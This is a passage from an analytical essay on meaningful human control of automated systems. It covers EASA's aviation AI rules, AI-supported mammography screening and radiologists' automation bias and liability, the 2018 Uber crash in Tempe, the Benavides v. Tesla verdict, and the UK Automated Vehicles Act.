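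EASA recognises at least part of this problem. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The person needs a workable role, with training, alerts, a means of overriding the system and a way to recover, and authorities should ask whether that role is realistic in abnormal conditions. The Tupolev had five people in the loop, and the one without an official function made the most useful remark.

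### The rules so far

None of these levels is yet part of a binding European regulation for aviation AI. EASA set out its programme in *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) and published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper in March 2024. Concept Papers are guidance, but EASA was already applying the earlier ones to particular certification projects through special conditions, so companies have had practical reasons to follow them.

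EASA published the first proposed rules on 10 November 2025, in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. The rules cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems at Levels 1 and 2. Assurance includes evidence that a trained system works reliably in the conditions its makers designed it for.

The proposal applies to aviation in general and leaves the details for aircraft, air traffic control and other areas to a second proposal. Bailey reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* that the agency planned to issue the second in 2026. AVweb reported in September that the comment period for the first had closed in March and that EASA still had to respond to the comments. The second proposal had not yet appeared.

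EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The paper extends the guidance to Level 3, including operations where the user may be "either remotely present, or not present". It also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from stored knowledge and logic. EASA describes it as the last Concept Paper planned under the 2023 roadmap.

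EASA does not appear close to giving machines control of the cockpit. Issue 02 initially excludes machine learning from the most safety-critical components, which would probably rule out a learned replacement for TCAS. EASA says in Halldale's article that certified systems may not keep learning in operation. Engineers have to train them offline and introduce each update through a controlled process. Mitchell says EASA doesn't expect to approve anything at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, or at 3B before 2050.

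The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, thinks even Level 2 goes too far. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers and cautioned against rules that could give AI any operational authority in safety-critical work. TCAS shows that pilots can work with a machine that has limited authority, but its rules can be inspected, it handles one narrow problem, and ICAO settled who should obey it. The association's objection is more convincing for opaque systems, because a pilot who can't predict an instruction or learn the reason for it has little basis for following it within seconds.

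According to Money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?*, EASA is preparing a survey on whether the public would accept five uses of AI, including drones that land themselves and airliners that taxi without a pilot steering. The agency will ask whether AI should recommend or decide, and whether people must always be able to intervene. In an earlier survey, aviation professionals accepted AI for analysis and assistance but wanted clear rules on legal responsibility and human intervention. Even with public approval, a system will still have to pass technical tests to be certified.

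## Reading mammograms with an AI assistant

EASA puts advisory software at the bottom of its scale of machine authority because the user can ignore the advice. Hospitals similarly describe their breast-screening software as support for the radiologist, but in one arrangement it also determines whether one or two radiologists examine a woman's images.

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Screening programmes invite healthy women for one every year or two, and nearly all the images are normal. European programmes generally use double reading, in which two radiologists examine each woman's images independently. Doubtful cases may go to a consensus conference, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes. The programme then either clears the woman or recalls her for further tests.

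A second reader helps catch more cancers. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, which covers more than 250,000 Danish mammograms, sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) was 63.7 per cent for the first reader alone and 73.9 per cent with double reading. But a second reading takes a specialist's time, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

### Three jobs for the software

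The AI's most limited role is to mark suspicious areas on the image for a radiologist who still reads every examination. In South Korea's national screening programme, one radiologist reads each mammogram. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in AI-STREAM, a study there, radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women when they used the AI's marks and 5.01 when they did not.

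Software can also replace the second reader. One radiologist and the program each assess the images, and if either is suspicious the case goes to a consensus meeting. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of this arrangement, two radiologists still read every examination without seeing the software's result, so the researchers could compare different pairings on the same women. One radiologist plus the software found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists did, with a margin of error from zero to 9 per cent. Because every examination had two human readers, the study couldn't show how radiologists behave when they know that their only partner is a program.

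In the third arrangement, the software scores each examination before anyone reads it and uses the score to assign one reader or two. It may also mark suspicious areas. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* calls this "support", while Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, calls the software a "partner". Under either name, radiologists still make every decision about recall.

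*Ten Years* pools the Korean study, ScreenTrustCAD and a trial of the third arrangement to estimate that 13 per cent more cancers were found, but advises readers not to use this estimate because the three studies addressed different questions. Shi and colleagues object to pooling studies of "human-AI teams" for the same reason.

### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested the third arrangement. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports its results from four screening sites in south-west Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading.

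The software, Transpara, scored examinations from 1 to 10. Its makers had calibrated it to give each score to about a tenth of examinations. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. If the software produced no score, the examination got standard double reading. The 16 participating radiologists rolled a die before each session to determine which group's images they would read.

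Radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but it hid the marks until the radiologist switched them on at the end of the reading. The highest-scoring 1 per cent or so carried a special flag, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9 per cent, about 255 of 655 women, so these radiologists were clearly willing to overrule the software on recall.

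Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group. False alarms, where the woman turned out not to have cancer, were almost equal at 772 and 765. The AI group had 44 per cent fewer readings.

Finding more cancers is useful only if it prevents worse outcomes later, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

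The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was at most 20 per cent worse than double reading, and it did. The plausible range ran from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases", which is a little stronger than that range allows. Sensitivity did rise significantly, from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent.

Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional 76 would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Some were probably tumours that standard reading would have found at the next round, when they were larger, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others may never have caused harm. Of the 76, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, though none of the increase was in the low-grade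 kind that doctors worry most about treating unnecessarily. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team plans to study the next screening round, which should help to separate the two explanations.

### Ten thousand women

The table converts the trial's counts to 10,000 women in each group.

| Per 10,000 women | AI-supported | Standard |
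|---|---|---|
| Examinations with one reader | 9,214 | 0 |
| Examinations with two readers | 786 | 10,000 |
| Total readings, including consensus meetings | 11,547 | 20,747 |
| Cancers found at screening | 64 | 50 |
| False alarms | 146 | 145 |
| Interval cancers | 15 or 16 | 17 or 18 |

In the AI group, more than nine in ten examinations had only one human reader. That reader could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, but first had to notice that it was difficult.

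An interim count covered about 40,000 women in the AI group. For every 10,000 of them, radiologists found 52 cancers in the roughly 720 examinations with the top score, which two people read, and nine in the roughly 9,200 that one person read. Only the single reader could have caught any interval cancers already visible in those 9,200 examinations. Even if all 15 or 16 had been visible there, that reader would have had about 25 cancers to catch. The true number is probably lower, because some interval cancers start growing after the screening and others will have been in examinations with the top score.

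Within the single-reader pile, the cancer rate varied greatly with the software's score. Among examinations scored 1 to 7, about one in 5,000 led to a cancer diagnosis. At 50 examinations an hour, a radiologist would read normal images for about 100 hours to find one cancer. Few people could stay alert for that long, and two tired readers might not do much better than one. This is the best argument for letting the software sort the examinations.

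People make a separate choice about which scores get one reader and which get two. Giving two readers to scores of 9 as well would add about 800 readings per 10,000 women and provide a second reader for about six of the nine cancers that one person found alone. The people who set the rule decide whether that's worth the time, but as with TCAS, the software applies the rule to each woman.

Other programmes divide the reading differently. In a Spanish trial described in AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, no radiologist read the examinations that the software rated as low risk, about two-thirds of the total. Cancer detection rose by 15 per cent, but recalls rose by nearly as much. Britain is testing an arrangement closer to Sweden's on almost 700,000 women, in which one specialist reads most images instead of the two who now read every scan. NHS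 England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* quotes its cancer director's assurance that "every scan will still be seen by a specialist".

### When the software misses a cancer

A single reader is a safeguard only if he or she would notice what the software missed. Taib, Chen and colleagues, mostly at the University of Nottingham, tested this in a small study published in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten experienced readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial program that marked suspicious areas. The researchers had chosen many cases that the program got wrong, including 14 cancers it had failed to mark and 14 normal examinations it had marked.

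AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity for the 14 cancers the program missed fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. For a typical reader, that means finding five or six of these cancers instead of ten. Eye tracking showed that readers' gaze paused slightly less often on these images with AI, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, so they seem to have searched a little less when the software showed them nothing.

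False marks did no such harm. On normal examinations that the program had marked, readers cleared 39 per cent with AI and 21 per cent without it. This would be surprising if readers simply followed the software. Each mark came with a score out of 100, and a low score may have reassured them. On one normal mammogram with marks scoring 35, 35 and 10, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI, and only two did with it.

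These percentages don't apply to an ordinary clinic. Two-thirds of the test cases were cancers, while a real programme might have one in 150. The software also missed far more of the cancers than it would in practice. The readers had little experience with AI, and all of them did the unaided round first. Still, 32 percentage points is a large drop to occur by chance in a study of this size.

An earlier eye-tracking study, in which twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without Transpara, was more encouraging. Their reading time and sensitivity were similar either way, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025). RSNA (2025), the North American radiology society, reports that the software improved their overall accuracy and helped them focus more on suspicious areas. The two studies are compatible because the software's marks direct radiologists' attention, which helps when the marks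 are right but hurts when the cancer is elsewhere.

MASAI's designers knew about this effect and showed radiologists the score first to create what Hernström and colleagues called a "beneficial bias". A radiologist who expects a normal image should raise fewer false alarms, and one who expects trouble should search harder. This bias works against a woman whose cancer gets a score of 3, because her radiologist sees a low score and no marks, and nobody else reads her images. The Nottingham results suggest that readers are least likely to catch a cancer in those circumstances.

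MASAI's overall results show that such losses didn't outweigh the gains, but they don't show how many there were. Lång's team is now running the same software on the control group's images, which will let them compare how radiologists did on low-scoring examinations with and without seeing the score. For the single reader, this is the most important comparison.

The danger may also grow after a trial ends. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial by Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna, who warns that radiologists who are used to good software may overlook a change in its performance after an update to the program or the mammography machine. She advises each hospital to test its system regularly on images from its own patients.

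### Mock jurors

In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer and was being sued. Each participant answered one question, which 2 Minute Medicine quotes: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" A "no" counted as finding the radiologist liable.

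AZmed, a company that sells radiology software, reports that 50.0 per cent of participants held the radiologist liable for missing a brain bleed when AI had also missed it, compared with 72.9 per cent when AI had flagged it. For lung cancer, the figures were 63.5 and 78.7 per cent. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, and only the software's output differed.

Information about the software's errors made participants more lenient. In the brain-bleed case, telling some of them that half of the software's warnings were false cut the share who blamed the radiologist for disagreeing with it from 72.9 to 48.8 per cent. Telling others how often the software's all-clear results were wrong reduced the share who blamed a radiologist who had agreed with it from half to a third, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*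 (2025).

A defence lawyer in a mammography case would have even better figures to cite. At MASAI's interim count, radiologists found no cancer in about 93 per cent of the women with the top score. A jury that heard this might forgive a radiologist for clearing a woman with that score. The patient's lawyer would presumably reply that even a warning that is usually wrong deserves a careful look, because a missed cancer can be fatal while a recall means a few anxious days.

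The same group then varied what the radiologist did. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a brain bleed that AI had flagged but the radiologist missed. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, with the AI result. In the other, she looked first without AI and then again with it, and reached the same wrong conclusion. AJMC (2026) reports that participants sided with the patient more often when the radiologist had looked only once, by about 22 percentage points.

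MASAI's procedure falls between those two. A radiologist there looked at the images before switching on the marks, but had already seen the score.

These results don't predict what a court would do. The participants read a short account and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other, and many countries don't use juries for such cases. Neither experiment involved mammograms. The finding that jurors blame a radiologist more for contradicting AI is still fairly solid, because it held for two diseases and the differences were large.

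### Blame for ignoring a warning and for following it

In a negligence case, a court generally asks whether the doctor did what a competent colleague would have done. If a radiologist misses a faint tumour, experts can disagree about whether anyone could have seen it at the time. A logged AI warning makes it harder to argue that nobody could have, because the log shows that the AI marked the tumour, where it was and when the radiologist could have seen the mark. Unless she wrote down why she dismissed it, she may have to reconstruct her reason years later for an image she looked at for half a minute.

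Following the software is also risky. Suppose the radiologist sees nothing wrong, switches on the marks, recalls the woman because of one of them, and the woman suffers a complication from an unnecessary biopsy. The log shows that the radiologist changed her assessment only after she saw the mark. The software's flag isn't a medical reason for the recall, particularly if she knew that most of its flags were false. She can also follow the software by clearing an image because it scored low. If that image contains a visible cancer, the low score may win her some sympathy from a jury, but it doesn't show that she searched the image properly.

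The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license doctors in the United States, said in 2024 that a physician who chooses to use AI is responsible for responding appropriately to its recommendations. That position fits a radiologist who switches on marks, but it fits the sorting arrangement badly, because the single reader chose neither the software nor the score at which a second reader joins in. A patient could reasonably direct a complaint about those choices at the hospital or the screening programme. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) that wider use of AI in screening would require clear regulatory frameworks.

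Missing a cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary recall, so a radiologist who worries about lawsuits has good reason to recall anyone the software flags. In MASAI, recalling every woman with the special flag would have added about 400 to the 1,110 recalls in the AI group. The radiologists didn't do this, which is partly why false alarms stayed level, but they were working in Sweden under a trial protocol. American radiologists who have read Bernstein's results might behave differently.

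Thomas Dratsch, who led an earlier experiment on automation bias in mammography, told RSNA that it can help if users feel accountable for their own decisions. A radiologist who expects to explain her reasoning has a motive to examine the image herself before she checks the software's marks. But if she expects to be sued whenever she disagrees with the software, she has a motive to agree with it.

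### Who decides in each arrangement

| Question | Marks on the image | Software as second reader | Sorting by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues the decision? | Radiologists decide on recall | The radiologist and the software each issue a reading; people settle disagreements | The software sets the number of readers; radiologists decide on recall |
| Who can stop or change it, and in how much time? | The reader, during a reading of about half a minute | Radiologists at the consensus meeting, before the woman gets her result | The reader can ask for a consensus meeting, but only during that one reading |
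| What can each party see? | The reader sees the image and the marks | In ScreenTrustCAD, readers didn't see the software's result; the consensus meeting did | The reader sees the score first and any marks last |
| Who would answer for a missed cancer? | The radiologist | The radiologist, and anyone at the meeting who dismissed the software's warning | The single reader, and perhaps whoever set the threshold |

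The last row describes what would probably happen, because Hernström and colleagues count cancers and readings but report no complaints, disciplinary cases or lawsuits.

In all three arrangements, the software uses only the image, while people also know what the woman has told them. In MASAI's AI group, 169 of the 1,110 recalls were for symptoms that women had reported. If a woman can feel a lump, that is a good reason to distrust a low score, but the one person reading her mammogram has to know about it.

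As a second reader, the software has more authority than the name suggests. If the software and the radiologist both clear an image, there is no meeting, and the software's "normal" replaces a second person's opinion. If the software flags an image, it can only send the case to people. Sorting has the same imbalance. A high score takes half a minute of a colleague's time, and a radiologist can easily correct it if it is wrong, but a wrong low score removes the person most likely to correct it.

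## Drivers who supervise an automated car

A driver who supervises an automated car may have two or three seconds to step in, and may have to do so after months in which the car needed no help. A radiologist, by comparison, has about half a minute for each mammogram and can look again if something seems odd.

The car steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver has to watch the road and take over when something goes wrong. The motor industry calls this Level 2 on a six-level scale from the standards body SAE International. Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known example. Companies often test more highly automated systems in the same way, with a paid operator in the driver's seat.

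People are bad at supervising automation, partly because reliable automation makes them complacent. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report on a death in Tempe, Arizona, cites research that found this in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants.

### The distance covered during a glance

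At 70 mph, the speed limit on British motorways, a car travels 31 metres every second. The table shows how far it goes if the driver looks away for five seconds, takes two seconds to recognise a danger and react, and then brakes as hard as the car allows. The operator in Tempe looked down for five seconds just before the crash. The braking rate is the one police measured for her car on that road, and the two-second reaction time is an assumption.

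| | At 45 mph | At 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Looking away for 5 seconds | 101 m | 156 m |
| Recognising the danger and reacting for 2 seconds | 40 m | 63 m |
| Braking to a stop | 22 m | 54 m |
| Total | 163 m | 273 m |

If a lorry is stationary in the lane 250 metres ahead when the driver looks down, and the car fails to detect it, she would still hit it at about 46 mph, even if she did everything correctly once she looked up. Two seconds is also a fairly optimistic reaction time for a driver who has to work out what the car is doing before she can correct it. The longest glance that investigators recorded on the Tempe trip lasted 26.5 seconds. At motorway speed, a car travels more than half a mile in that time.

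### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system was on its second lap of an 11-mile test route. Rafaela Vasquez was alone in the car, in the driver's seat. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The NTSB used the car's data and cabin camera to reconstruct the last six seconds before the car hit her.

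| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | |
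| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, and holds back braking for one second | |
| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Herzberg died at the scene.

The sensors had therefore detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software predicted her movements poorly. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a new object even though she was walking steadily across the road. The software also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this, because it trained its operators to watch for them, and its cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times.

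Uber's engineers added the one-second pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard while the operator took over, but the software didn't alert the operator when the pause began. If the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision when the pause ended, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gently, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

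Vasquez looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, including 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash. Streetlights lit the road and nothing blocked the view.

The NTSB and her lawyers both describe her as not watching the road, but they disagree about what she was looking at. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip, and the NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work phone on her knee, which displayed a messaging program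 for Uber employees.

### What Uber had changed

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other used a laptop to note anything unusual. Uber then installed a tablet that made the notes easier to enter and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. That operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague in the car to notice if they used a phone.

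Uber had also set the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system on, using 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but an independent British test on a closed course also found that the standard car would have stopped or slowed considerably.

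Each change had a technical or commercial reason, but together they left one person as the main protection against a software failure. A camera recorded every operator, but Uber's supervisors rarely watched the videos. In the ten months or so before March 2018, they caught 18 operators using phones, and Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash, although she had completed the route 73 times.

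The driver and the software had very little information about each other's work. The tablet showed the route and the car's movement, so even if she had looked at it, she would not have learned that the software was having trouble classifying something ahead. The software had no live measure of where she was looking, yet it depended on her to brake. She could take control at any moment by steering, braking or accelerating, but an alert 0.2 seconds before impact comes too late for what military writers call meaningful human control.

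After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sends an immediate alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also removed the one-second pause and kept the Volvo's safety systems on. In Uber's simulation, the revised software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

### What happened to the operator and the company

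Uber settled with Herzberg's family within eleven days, as Vanian (2018) reported in *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*. The family's lawyer did not disclose the terms.

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the question of charges to another county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but didn't explain why. She recommended more work on what the person in the driver's seat could have seen, and sent the case back.

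Prosecutors then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR reports that her lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out alone. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

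The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. By law the NTSB doesn't assign blame, and nobody can use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. But a reader could easily take "probable cause" as a finding of fault.

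Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, argues that this finding contradicts the NTSB's own analysis, which describes at length how automation makes supervisors less attentive. The contradiction is only partial, because a person can still be responsible for a predictable failure. But the more predictable the failure was, the stronger the case against the company that relied on it not happening.

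### Benavides v. Tesla

Unlike Vasquez, an employee with three weeks of training, George McGee was a customer. On 25 April 2019, he was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

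Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla in a federal court in Miami. In August 2025, the jury held Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee responsible for the rest, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The jury ordered Tesla to pay about 43 million dollars in compensation for its share and another 200 million in punitive damages, meant to punish and deter. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by a law firm that defends companies, calls this the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

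Much of the argument was about the name Autopilot. Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million in Autopilot crash* reports that the plaintiffs' lead lawyer said the name showed Tesla was willing to mislead people, since the system only helps a driver with tasks such as changing lanes and slowing down. Tesla had also encouraged people elsewhere to think the system could do more than this. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the judge's pre-trial opinion mentions a 2016 Tesla video that told viewers the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". It later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage.

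The plaintiffs also argued that the car was badly designed because it let McGee use Autopilot on a kind of road the system wasn't built for, and did too little to check that he was paying attention. After an earlier fatal Autopilot crash in Florida, in 2016, the NTSB had already asked six manufacturers, including Tesla, to find better ways of detecting when a driver stops paying attention.

Tesla's lawyers answered that the plaintiffs had invented a story that blamed the car, when McGee had accepted responsibility from the first day. They also pointed out that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. This is Tesla's best argument about the crash itself, because a driver who is pressing the accelerator has taken back part of the driving. It is weaker against the complaint about attention, because trusting the car to cope with whatever is ahead may lead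 a driver both to press the pedal and to search the floor.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict and said the trial evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in autumn 2026. Tesla argues that McGee's recklessness caused the collision, not a defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs reply that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that the car was defective (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

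Several outside groups have joined in:

- The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If that means three times Tesla's own 43 million dollars, the total would fall from 243 million to about 172 million.
- U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) records a business coalition's objection to any legal duty to include safety features that are not standard in the industry.
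- An association of plaintiffs' lawyers rejects the claim that such verdicts hold back innovation and says they give companies a reason to make safer products, according to Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*.

A jury divides fault according to how much each party contributed to the harm, but awards punitive damages according to how badly a party behaved. A company with a third of the fault could therefore still deserve punishment. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues instead that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. Whether Tesla behaved badly enough to deserve punishment is a harder question, and the appeal court may well disagree with the jury about it.

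### Moral crumple zones and responsibility gaps

Two academic ideas give opposite accounts of what goes wrong with blame after a crash like these. The first is the "moral crumple zone", a term coined by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. This is a severe form of what researchers call an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which a person answers for something the machine has at least partly decided.

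The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people can fairly hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person could predict and control what it did. The maker of an ordinary machine usually can, and so can an operator who follows the manual. But a machine that learns from experience may come to behave in ways that neither of them could have foreseen. If it then hurts someone, there is what Matthias called a responsibility gap, because no person had enough control to deserve the blame and blaming the machine would be pointless.

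The Tempe crash doesn't look like a responsibility gap, because the system's most damaging features were choices that people had made and could explain. Someone decided that the software should discard an object's path whenever its label changed, that it should wait a second before braking, and that one operator was enough. Uber reversed all three decisions after the crash. Machine learning may have contributed to the misclassifications, and perhaps nobody could have predicted that the software would label a woman pushing a bicycle as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. But engineers can know that experimental software will make mistakes, and keep another safeguard in place, without predicting any particular mistake.

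Elish's idea fits better, though not perfectly. The operator is the only one of the people and organisations the NTSB criticised who has a criminal conviction, and she had no say in the braking rules, the staffing or the Volvo's disabled safety systems. But she had more control than the term suggests. She could have watched the road, and the NTSB thinks that would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

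The main point of the reply to Elish is that a driver who accepts the task of watching and then ignores it deserves the blame. Vasquez took the job voluntarily, passed the training and knew that Uber banned phones. True Story Award's *I'm the Operator* mentions a poster in Uber's garage that showed a driver staring at a phone, with the warning "It Can Wait". Complacency may explain why attention drifts after an hour of uneventful driving. It is a poorer explanation for the television show, because the streaming records show that it began at 9.16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road.

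The reply is convincing about Vasquez, but it doesn't help Uber, because her share of the blame doesn't reduce anybody else's. Uber had dismissed or retrained 18 operators within a year for looking at a phone, as she had, so it knew that its main safeguard sometimes failed. If she deserved a conviction for failing to do a task that people do badly, Uber's decision to rely on her alone surely needed a fuller public answer than a private settlement and a one-page letter. Her conviction may have been fair, but the overall result was not.

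In the Tesla case, the blame was more evenly spread. The jury gave the driver two-thirds of the fault, but Tesla had to defend its name, advertising and design in public, and it owes far more than most drivers could ever pay. The result resembles that of the experiment by Longin and colleagues, in which participants divided responsibility between a driver and an AI warning system. It also depended on the kind of proceeding, because a civil jury can split fault by percentage between a person and a company, while a criminal court has to convict or acquit whoever the prosecutor charges. In Arizona, that was only Vasquez.

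### The British alternative

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle who answers for a crash before one happens. Under the Act, a car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally with nobody watching the car or the road in order to step in. The government must authorise each such car, and a named company, the "authorised self-driving entity", must answer for how it drives. This company may be the manufacturer or the software developer.

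The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, that person can't be prosecuted for how it drives, so if it speeds or runs a red light, the regulator has to pursue the company. It can fine the company, order changes, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A company that conceals safety information or gives false information commits a crime, and the managers involved may too. The user must still be fit to drive and keeps duties unrelated to how the car drives, such as insuring it. An injured person claims from the car's insurer under an earlier law, without proving whose fault the crash was, and the insurer can try to recover the money from the company.

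When the car needs the user to take over, it must issue a "transition demand", a signal that the user can notice, and allow enough time to respond. During that time, the car must keep driving safely and legally. The user keeps the immunity until they take control or the time runs out, whichever comes first. If the time runs out and the user has done nothing, the car must still deal with the situation safely, for instance by stopping, but the user can be prosecuted as a driver from that point.

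The Act doesn't set a number of seconds. An international regulation on cars that keep their own lane on motorways requires at least ten seconds between the demand and the start of an emergency stop if the driver doesn't respond. At 70 mph, a car travels 313 metres in that time, compared with the 63 metres allowed for recognising a danger in the earlier table. In Tempe, the alert came less than four metres before the impact.

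The rule could still produce a moral crumple zone, though a much smaller one. A user may be slow to notice the demand because the car has indicated for the past two hours that she needn't watch, and she then becomes answerable when she is poorly prepared to drive. How fair that is will depend mostly on how long the warning lasts and what the car does if she doesn't respond.

The Act wouldn't have protected either Vasquez or McGee. Uber's car and Autopilot both needed someone to watch them, so neither would have met the definition, and the person in the seat would have remained the driver. The law removes blame only from people who are allowed to stop watching. It does offer people in McGee's position a rule on marketing. Once that part is in force, it will be an offence to advertise a car in a way that is likely to make drivers wrongly believe it can drive itself. A British prosecutor could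 then put the plaintiffs' argument about the name "Autopilot" to a court even if no one had died.

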